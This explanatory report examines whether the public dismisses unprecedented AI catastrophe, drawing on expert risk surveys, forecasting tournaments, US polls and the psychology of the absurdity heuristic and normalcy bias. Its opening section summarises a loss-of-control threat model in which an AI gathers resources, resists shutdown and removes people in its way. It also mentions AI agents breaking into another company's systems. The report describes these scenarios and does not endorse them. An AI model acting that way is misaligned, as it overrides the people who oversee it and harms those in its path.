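# Public perception of unprecedented AI catastrophe: the absurdity heuristic, normalcy bias and the evidence

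## What is an AI catastrophe without precedent, and what would count as neglecting it?

An AI catastrophe is a disaster on the scale of a whole society or the human species that artificial intelligence causes or makes possible. None has happened. Writers on catastrophic risk have long argued that people dismiss disasters nobody has lived through, either because such events sound absurd or because people assume ordinary life will go on, and AI is now a common example. Polls and experiments can test this psychological claim, but only once researchers specify which disaster people supposedly dismiss and what counts as dismissing it.

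### The outcomes that surveys ask about

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives general readers the usual account, which starts with companies handing more and more work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. While pursuing a goal that a person gave it, an agent may take steps that the person would have forbidden. A far more capable system whose goal differed from the one its makers intended might gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. In the worst version, it removes the people who stand in its way.

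Deliberate misuse requires no such failure, because the system does what its user wants and the user wants to do harm. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses a scheme from Dan Hendrycks and co-authors. The scheme's examples of misuse include propaganda, surveillance and a pathogen that terrorists design with AI's help. It also covers competitive races that push people to deploy unsafe systems, and accidents inside careless organisations. Researchers disagree about which of these matters most. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, while fewer named systems that pursue goals contrary to human intentions.

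Loss of control and misuse are causes, and human extinction is a possible result of either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction strictly, as the death of every human. A disaster that killed billions or brought down every government would not meet that definition unless something else killed the survivors. Most surveys of experts ask about something broader. The standard wording is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes a future in which everyone lives but nobody has any say in what happens.

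The term "catastrophe" is even looser. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings over several rounds. Its 272 participants gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business went on as usual. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused on the order of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so a bad enough financial accident would qualify.

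None of the extreme outcomes has a historical record, and human extinction could not have one because no one would survive to write it. Loss of control has partial precedents, such as the AI agents at OpenAI that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, but in no case was the loss permanent. Criminals already misuse AI, but no one has used it to kill millions of people.

Without past cases to count, forecasters have to argue by analogy, and their conclusions depend largely on which analogy they choose. Optimists described in the Los Angeles Times point to nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K bug, feared disasters that people averted by adapting. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, rejects the comparison with familiar technologies. "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us," he told the BBC, as International Business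 Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof, and she does not think predictions of AI catastrophe are.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers one kind of sceptic by arguing that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is correct, and it means that difficulty in conceiving of a threat is not enough reason to call it improbable. But it does not make the threat more probable, since many things that are hard to conceive of never happen.

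### Three meanings of neglect

People who say the public neglects AI catastrophe can mean at least three different things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

They may mean denial, the belief that the event cannot happen. Asking people whether AI could ever end humanity is enough to detect it. If most people say it could, most are not in denial, though their views may be wrong in other ways.

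Neglect may mean underestimation, where a person accepts that the event is possible but gives it too low a probability. To show this, a pollster needs a numerical estimate from the public and a defensible figure to compare it with.

Or they may mean that people accept the risk but don't act on it. Someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still never raise it with a politician, vote on it or mention it when a pollster asks what worries them. AI researchers show the same pattern. In December 2024 about half the researchers in one large survey put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power at 10% or more. Yet when another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report that covers both surveys, points out that the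 samples and methods differ and that the findings are compatible. A person may think an extreme risk is far from negligible and still spend the working day on other problems.

Inaction is also the hardest of the three to identify as neglect, because people who agree about a risk can disagree about the remedy. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI development over the next five years were faster than it is now, and 34% said they would be most optimistic if it were slower, Portfolio reports. Someone who expects danger but favours faster development may be mistaken without having neglected the danger.

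### What the experts estimate

Weather forecasters can check their predictions against thousands of past days, but an unprecedented AI catastrophe has no past cases to check against. The nearest thing to a benchmark is the judgement of people who know the subject.

The most-cited figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Of these, 1,321 answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment. According to Kauk, their median estimate of the probability was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median therefore doesn't represent a consensus,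 though people sometimes read it as one, and some published researchers put the risk at zero.

In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question.

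AI Impacts collected the next round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median had doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean had moved much less, to 18.3%. Answers probably cluster on round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median that far. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Portfolio also reports the survey's weaknesses. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about a tenth of the recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. The answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

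On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, later simplified this figure, describing the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The researchers were answering a wider question, which also included permanent disempowerment without mass death.

Another set of estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Its existential-risk tournament, published in 2023, compared the forecasts of specialists in each risk with those of superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting contests. The institute asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026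 in which the institute asked a new panel of AI experts much the same question and had them assume either slow or rapid progress up to 2030.

| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI domain experts, tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts in 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
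| AI experts in 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the tournament, the experts' figure for 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters'. The 2026 experts' answers for 2100 vary nearly as much, depending on which scenario they imagine. This suggests that some of the disagreement about catastrophe comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. It is also unclear which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years and did not resemble this one. Domain experts know the technology, but some chose the field because they already feared it.

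The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 forecasters and specialists selected because they disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

In September 2026 individual estimates reached a much larger audience, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was speaking for himself and considers the risk from today's models low. Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according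 to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, at about 50% without a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, at a reported 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

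Irving and Nanda both appear in a series of video interviews with current and former AI laboratory staff by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Palisade's admission that it recruited through personal contacts and that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, so the interviewees are not a representative sample. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, by contrast considers the fear of an AI takeover overblown. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compares LeCun's estimate of the risk, effectively zero, with the 99% given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and attributes such disagreements to whether an expert sees AI as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

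A smaller survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts shows the same range. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked them about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%, others thought the risk low, and some said too little is known to give an estimate.

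Chatbots show almost none of this disagreement when asked for the figure. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating the results of published expert polls.

Suppose a member of the public puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1%. That is a tenth of the median AI researcher's latest answer, but well within the range of researchers' answers. Someone who answers 50% is far above the median but agrees with Irving. Neither answer can simply be called wrong. A report can defend only the narrower claim that the public's answer is lower or higher than a named group's answer to the same question about the same period.

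One such comparison comes from the 2026 panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, which estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage before the end of 2050. The public's estimate was 35%, the median expert's 62% and the median superforecaster's 70%. The two expert groups roughly agree and the public is well below both, which gives some support to the claim that the public underestimates the risk. But the event in question is a large accident rather than a catastrophe without precedent. Superforecasters, who were sceptical about mass death in the tournament, gave the highest estimate for this event.

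### What polls and experiments can show

Some claims about the public concern how common a belief is, and others concern what causes it. They require different kinds of study.

To find out how common a belief is, a pollster needs a sample that resembles the population. The surest way to get one is to draw a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The margin of error is then how far the poll's figure may differ from the true one only because the pollster questioned a sample rather than everyone. By convention, the margin is wide enough to cover this difference in 95 samples out of 100. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half.

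The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults from September 2026. The formula gives a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, and the published margin is 3. The poll found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was of similar size, the margin on the difference is nearly 4 points, so the rise could be chance. These margins cover only chance, and a poll can be distorted by far more if its wording is loaded or if uninterested people tend to refuse.

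Self-selection can dominate a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk began, their median answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was already between 40% and 60%.

Estimates rose after the talk, but the design cannot isolate the reason because there was no comparison group that answered the questions twice without hearing the speaker. The arguments may have persuaded people, or people may have felt some pressure to agree. An experiment removes that ambiguity by assigning treatments at random. The groups are then alike on average beforehand, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the treatment. Field, for instance, had survey software give each of 111 AI experts one of four passages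 to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a neutral news article used as the baseline.

An experiment of this kind can show that a passage changes minds. Field's experts were mostly conference authors, plus students and personal contacts, so their answers can't show how many people in a country hold the view. A representative poll can estimate that number, but it can't establish why people hold the view. Among Field's respondents, those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least worried. Unfamiliarity may keep people calm, or calm people may see no reason to read about the subject, and the correlation fits both explanations equally well. Researchers who can afford it combine the two methods by randomly assigning different texts or wordings within a representative sample.

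## How do the absurdity heuristic and normalcy bias work, and what do they predict about AI?

The belief that people dismiss disasters without precedent rests on several psychological claims. The absurdity heuristic is about what people find believable, normalcy bias is about how they respond to warnings, and the no-precedent discount is about how they estimate risks nobody has lived through. The evidence comes mostly from studies of how people react to floods and smoke-filled rooms, and how they judge causes of death and small gambles. Applying it to AI is an extrapolation, and some of the mechanisms predict opposite reactions.

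### The absurdity heuristic

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer quickly. One of the best documented is representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles the typical case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in a blog post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), that people also use this shortcut in reverse, judging an event less probable the less it resembles what typically happens. His examples of things that sound absurd included an egg that unscrambles itself, water that flows uphill and machines that think.

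The absurdity heuristic usually works, because most absurd-sounding things don't happen. Yudkowsky describes three situations in which it causes systematic errors, or bias. In one, people know the underlying laws but still judge by appearances. Most objects fall, so a rising object looks absurd, but anyone who can calculate the lift of a helium balloon ought to trust the calculation. Many people find that hard until they see the balloon rise. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling stock in a radio telephone company, partly because of his "absurd" statements that a human voice would soon cross the Atlantic.

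People can also dismiss statistical evidence because it conflicts with appearances. Yudkowsky believes studies show that extra spending on medicine has no net effect, and he thinks people who reject this finding because it sounds absurd are relying on the surface rule that medicine cures. The example is contentious, since a person might also reject the finding after reading the studies.

The last situation matters most for AI. Over a long enough period, the world may change so much that what is typical now is a poor guide to what will be typical then, and Yudkowsky thinks fifty years is long enough. He still thinks some things can't happen. As far as anyone knows, no surprise of the 20th century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew in 1850.

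Unlike with the balloon, no one has a theory from which to calculate the probability of AI catastrophe, and AI researchers' estimates differ too widely to replace a calculation. The charge that people are biased when they call AI catastrophe absurd therefore depends mainly on the claim about long-range change, which Yudkowsky supports with a broad reading of history.

He writes that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has "done worse than maximum entropy", meaning worse than professing complete ignorance and treating the possibilities as equally likely. Some commenters under the post disagreed. One objected that the absurd-sounding things that came true are a highly selected sample, and recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half had turned out right or nearly right. This commenter thought that, across all the predictions people made, a sense of the absurd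 probably does beat ignorance. Another replied that calling something absurd means giving it a probability of 1% or less, so a forecaster who does this is penalized heavily each time such a thing happens.

Suppose that one of ten absurd-sounding claims comes true, and that each forecaster is scored by the probability they gave to that whole set of outcomes. A sceptic who gave every claim 1% scores 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.9%. Someone who professed ignorance and gave every claim 50% scores 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The sceptic does nine times better, though a forecaster who gave every claim 10% would score 3.9% and beat both. If two of the ten claims come true, the sceptic's score drops to about 0.009%, a tenth of the score for answering 50%. A 1% estimate therefore does better than a 50% estimate as long as fewer than about 15% of absurd-sounding claims come true. Neither side in the exchange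 gave a count of how many do.

The more confident a dismissal is, the fewer surprises it takes to show that it was overconfident. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were right 90% of the time. By the same scoring rule, people with that record would have done better to answer fifty-fifty every time. These questions were about established facts, and the future of an unfamiliar technology is unlikely to be easier to judge. A scenario's strangeness may be a fair reason to lower its probability, but it can't justify calling the scenario impossible.

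Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more sharply to absurdity when a plan depends on it, as a guard against cheats. They might find a stranger odd for claiming to have seen a little blue man in the street, but they would suspect a scam if he asked for their wallet and promised that a little blue man would bring gold in return. Warnings about AI often come with a request for funds, laws or a halt to research, so a listener may be reacting to the request as much as to the scenario. Yudkowsky introduces the whole idea with an "if", and his post reports no experiment on it or on the absurdity heuristic generally.

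Experiments on representativeness complicate this picture, because detail can make an improbable event seem more likely. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran on professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the same suspension would occur. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events can't be more likely together than either is alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the story more coherent. A step-by-step account of how an AI system escapes control could seem more plausible for the same reason,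 even to people who find the bare claim "AI will end humanity" ridiculous.

### Normalcy bias

Normalcy bias originally described how people respond to warnings. They receive an alert or see signs of danger, and carry on as usual. They may agree that fires and floods happen, but they fail to recognise that one has started and act in time.

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley showed one way such delay arises, in experiments that Yudkowsky summarises. They let smoke into a room while people sat inside. Of those who were alone, 75% left to report it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, somebody reported the smoke only 38% of the time. The figure fell to 10% when one unsuspecting person sat with two of the experimenters' confederates, who deliberately ignored the smoke.

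If three strangers acted independently, each with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it in 1 − 0.25³ of the groups, or 98%. The actual rate was lower, so the presence of others must have held people back. Psychologists give two explanations. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves the reporting to somebody else. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and takes their calm as a sign that there is no emergency. Yudkowsky points out that selfishness can't explain the result, because the people in the room were in apparent danger themselves.

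The comparison varied who else was in the room but not the smoke, so it can show that other people's inaction delays a response, but not that people respond more slowly to a danger because it is new to them. The social effect is the part that carries over to AI. Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask why nobody is doing anything about a risk to humanity may themselves be checking whether anyone else has reacted.

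Writers on extinction have since broadened the term. *Normalcy bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, defines it as refusing to plan for or react to a disaster that has never happened. The post gives the example of building on flood plains, in words close to Yudkowsky's. By this definition, a person can show normalcy bias without having received a warning.

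The smoke experiments don't support using "normalcy bias" in that wider sense. Someone could be complacent about the next fifty years and still respond quickly to an alarm, so a poll on whether AI might end humanity can't detect normalcy bias in the original sense. To detect it, researchers would need a specific warning that people could act on and a record of how long they took to do so.

### Why a missing precedent can lower perceived risk

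The no-precedent discount starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, how common 41 causes of death were. Participants usually knew which causes killed the most people and which killed the fewest, but they thought accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also overestimated the number of dramatic deaths, such as those from tornadoes.

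A follow-up study looked at two newspapers on opposite coasts. People's judgements correlated at 0.89 and 0.85 with the number of deaths each paper had reported, even after the researchers controlled for how common each cause of death was. The newspapers may have shaped what readers believed, though Slovic and colleagues allow that readers' existing interests may also shape what editors print.

People have no examples to remember of an event that has never happened. The classic evidence of how this affects their judgment comes from floods. The geographer Robert Kates (1962) questioned people who managed homes and businesses on flood plains, mainly in LaFollette, Tennessee, which had flooded badly in 1950. In passages that Slovic and colleagues quote, he called them "very much prisoners of their experience". The floods they had recently been through seemed to limit how large a loss they worried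 about, which he attributed to an inability "to conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

Kates also compared LaFollette with five other towns. Managers in Aurora, Indiana, and Darlington, Wisconsin, mostly felt certain that floods would come again, and both towns had taken elaborate precautions. In Desert Hot Springs, California, and Watkins Glen, New York, people thought floods improbable and had done little or nothing. Kates attributed the precautions to repeated experience. Some of the difference may reflect actual risk, though, since a town that floods often has more reason to expect a flood.

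Protection can make people discount a risk even more. According to Yudkowsky, Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that dams and levees make floods less frequent but apparently give people a false sense of security, so they take fewer precautions. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises. Suppose a river floods every five years and does $10 million of damage each time, an average of $2 million a year. If a levee cuts the floods to one every fifty years, but the town behind it grows until a flood does $150 million of damage, the average rises to $3 million a year.

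American insurance rules can reinforce the mistake. Ludy and Kondolf note in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees* that land behind a levee certified against the 100-year flood counts as outside the official floodplain, although a larger flood could still cover it. In California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, some of this land is below sea level and open to development.

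Yudkowsky generalizes from the flood studies that people who have lived through small hazards treat them as an upper bound on how bad hazards can get. He argues that people may tend to underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The closest event he mentions, the Toba eruption of about 73,000 BCE, may have left only a few thousand human survivors, but it predates writing. For AI, the equivalent of a small flood would be a chatbot's mistake or a limited security breach that people come to regard as the worst the technology can do.

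Experts also underestimate the risk of events they have not seen before. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included two Nobel laureates in economics, relied on a historical model that gave a negligible probability to the market conditions of 1998. On a single day that year, the fund lost more than 500 million dollars. It had used data rather than memory to judge the risk but made the same error. A model fitted to a quiet period will underestimate the risk of a crisis, however precise its estimates are.

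People also underestimate causes that nobody has pointed out to them. Slovic and colleagues showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, including a category for all other problems. In one version, they removed the branches for starting, ignition and mischief. The share that students assigned to "other" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8% to cover the missing causes, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. Both the public and experts may therefore underestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe with a cause missing from the usual lists.

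Chance alone can make many people complacent about a rare risk. Hydrologists call a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year a 100-year flood. If many households, each on a different river, face this risk for 30 years, about 74% of them (0.99³⁰) will never see a flood and could conclude from experience that there is no risk. The rest would overestimate it. A household that saw one flood in 30 years would put the risk at more than 3% a year, about three times the true figure. No household's own record gives the right answer, because the expected number of floods in 30 years is 0.3 and a household can only see a whole number of them.

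Thirty dry years are weak evidence of safety. Suppose a person starts out thinking that a yearly risk of 1% and no risk at all are equally likely. Thirty dry years have a 0.74 probability if the risk is real and are certain if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the risk is real falls from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74 + 1), or about 43%. That drop is far too small to justify treating the danger as nil.

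Researchers could find the true figure for floods by surveying enough households, since 26% of them would remember at least one. This method can't work for extinction, because everyone who answered would belong to a species that has so far survived.

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the neglect of rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it. Fishing communities can learn restraint as they watch their catches shrink, but people may get no such warning before a rare catastrophe. Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, a reversal of the pattern often seen with familiar, frightening hazards.

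### Learning about a rare event by experience or by description

Whether people neglect a rare event depends partly on how they learned about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two options with different payoffs. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half pressed two buttons as often as they liked to sample the outcomes, then chose one button for real money.

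In the problem most like a catastrophe, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. It was chosen by 36% of the 25 students who read the odds and 72% of the 25 who sampled the outcomes by pressing buttons. Among those who sampled, all 12 who saw the large loss in less than 10% of their samples gambled, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if experience makes people give rare events too little weight.

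Hertwig and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that students took few samples, a median of 15 presses for both buttons together, and 78% of them met the rare event less often than its probability implied. In a small sample, a person is more likely to see a rare event too seldom than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times and the event has a 10% chance on every draw, about 285 will see it twice, as expected, while 323 will see it more often and 392 will see it once or never. The second reason is that students relied more on recent samples, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The later half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

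Researchers have disagreed about how much of the gap is due to sampling error. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that it explains the whole gap. Barron and Ursino describe that view in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), but argue that there is also a psychological effect. A credible estimate of the risk from AI ought to correct people who have merely missed some information, but it may do little if years of uneventful experience also lead them to discount what they know.

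The stakes in these experiments were tiny, at 2 cents a point, and "rare" meant anything up to a 20% chance. A larger problem with applying the result to AI is that people learn about AI catastrophe by reading or hearing about it, not by sampling it. Students who read the odds chose as if they gave the rare event more weight than its probability, which is also what prospect theory, the leading psychological account of choices between described gambles, predicts. A person who goes by reports of a 10% risk should, if anything, overreact. The neglect theory applies only if people rely instead on their own uneventful dealings with AI.

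Writing about climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) argues that worry drives people to take precautions, and that personal experience creates worry far more effectively than statistics do. On average, people worry less about a rare event than its probability warrants until it happens, and then they worry too much. Slovic and colleagues describe the same pattern in earthquake insurance. Californians and others rush to buy it after a quake, then buy less and less as their memories fade.

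Weber adds that people think of distant events in abstract terms, and abstractions arouse little feeling. She was writing about climate change, but the point would apply just as well to a loss of control over AI at some unknown date. She concedes that reading or hearing about a small risk sometimes leads people to overweight it and sometimes to ignore it, as when they turn down subsidised flood insurance. She suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the difference may depend on how frightening the hazard feels.

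The availability heuristic can also raise estimates of risk. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an improbable hazard may make it easier to imagine and so make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence indicates. In the 1970s, leading researchers on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, raised the remote possibility of contamination by new organisms. They at first won praise for their responsibility, but soon regretted mentioning the risk when publicity focused on the scariest scenarios. Slovic and colleagues add that vivid films such as *Jaws* and *The China Syndrome* can have a similar effect. Many people have seen an AI catastrophe in a film, although no one remembers a real one. If imagined examples affect estimates as much as remembered ones, the lack of precedent may not lower people's estimates of the risk from AI.

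People may have a limited capacity for worry. Weber cites an experiment in which Argentine farmers received a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. They became more concerned about the climate and less concerned about politics, although nothing political had changed. Weber also writes that people tend to stop after taking one precaution. Farmers who feared global warming in the early 1990s were likely to change their production methods, protect their prices or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. Taking one step seemed to relieve their worry, whether or not it had dealt with the danger.

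### Predictions about AI

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky warned against taking too much pleasure in accusing people of bias, because every uncomfortable truth will match the pattern of some psychological error. Showing that a bias could produce a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. He also noted that nobody had yet built up an experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk. However, the absurdity heuristic and normalcy bias predict some of what people will say and do, and researchers can test those predictions without knowing how dangerous AI is.

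1. Most people will call human extinction from AI impossible, or give it a probability close to zero. The absurdity heuristic implies this because extinction resembles nothing in ordinary life, and the availability heuristic implies it if people rely on remembered examples.

2. People will rate unfamiliar risks lower than familiar ones of similar size. This follows from the absurdity heuristic and the no-precedent discount. Psychometric research on dread and unknown risk suggests the reverse, that newness makes a hazard more alarming.

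3. The more a scenario resembles science fiction, the less people will believe it. Yudkowsky thinks that phrases such as "end of the world" move people into the realm of myth and novels, where they judge a story by taste, though he calls this an anecdotal observation. The availability heuristic predicts the opposite, since a film supplies a ready example.

4. Psychological distance and abstractness will lower concern. Weber's account implies that people will worry less about a catastrophe set decades away, or stated in general terms, than about a near and concrete one with the same probability.

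5. Direct experience of powerful AI and news of serious incidents will raise concern, which will fade if nothing further happens. This comes from the research on decisions from experience. The same research implies that harmless daily use will reassure people, and the flood studies imply that a small incident may become the ceiling on what they expect.

6. People who say they accept the risk will seldom make it a priority. Limited worry would produce this result, and so would pluralistic ignorance, with everybody waiting for somebody else to react. Scope insensitivity, the failure of concern to grow with the number of victims, would produce it too. Normalcy bias in the strict sense predicts inaction only where people have received a warning that they could act on.

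## How many people say that AI could end humanity?

Pollsters have asked Americans about human extinction from AI many times since the spring of 2023. Depending on the question and the date, between about a third and three-quarters have said that it concerns them or that they see a real risk of it. A much smaller share dismiss it altogether, although the absurdity heuristic predicts that most people will.

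### Seven polls of Americans

Public First, a research firm in London, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Respondents who chose "almost certain" may have meant that destruction itself is almost certain or only that a risk of it almost certainly exists.

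News sites reported this judgement about risk as an emotion. Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, and Landymore (2026) was titled *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people can see a moderate risk without being terrified of it. In a YouGov (2026) survey that ended on 2 April, 1,099 adult citizens chose from a list all the feelings they had about advances in AI. Only 23% chose "scared", while 54% chose "cautious". Fear may have grown by September, when AI researchers' warnings filled the news, but Politico's figure can't show this because it measures perceived risk.

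On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported an even higher figure, with 73% of American adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The question is easy to agree with, since something can threaten human survival without ending it. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many people who fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of misuse rather than loss of control.

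YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. These figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the sample must have held both views. The views are compatible, because a weapon can kill people without being more intelligent than they are, but respondents who held both can't have been picturing a takeover by a superior intelligence.

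Many people were already worried in 2023. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* cites a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of 4,415 adults said AI could threaten the future of civilization. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters two months later, in which three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

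Several of these pollsters relied on online panels, which people choose to join. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll of 1,004 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Interviewers reached most of them by telephone, and the rest answered online after a text message. In early March 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The question was about control rather than extinction, but the result makes it less likely that widespread worry about AI is just a product of using online panels.

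In the table below, quotation marks enclose the words of the pollster or of the news report on the poll.

| Poll and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI "could destroy humanity" | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
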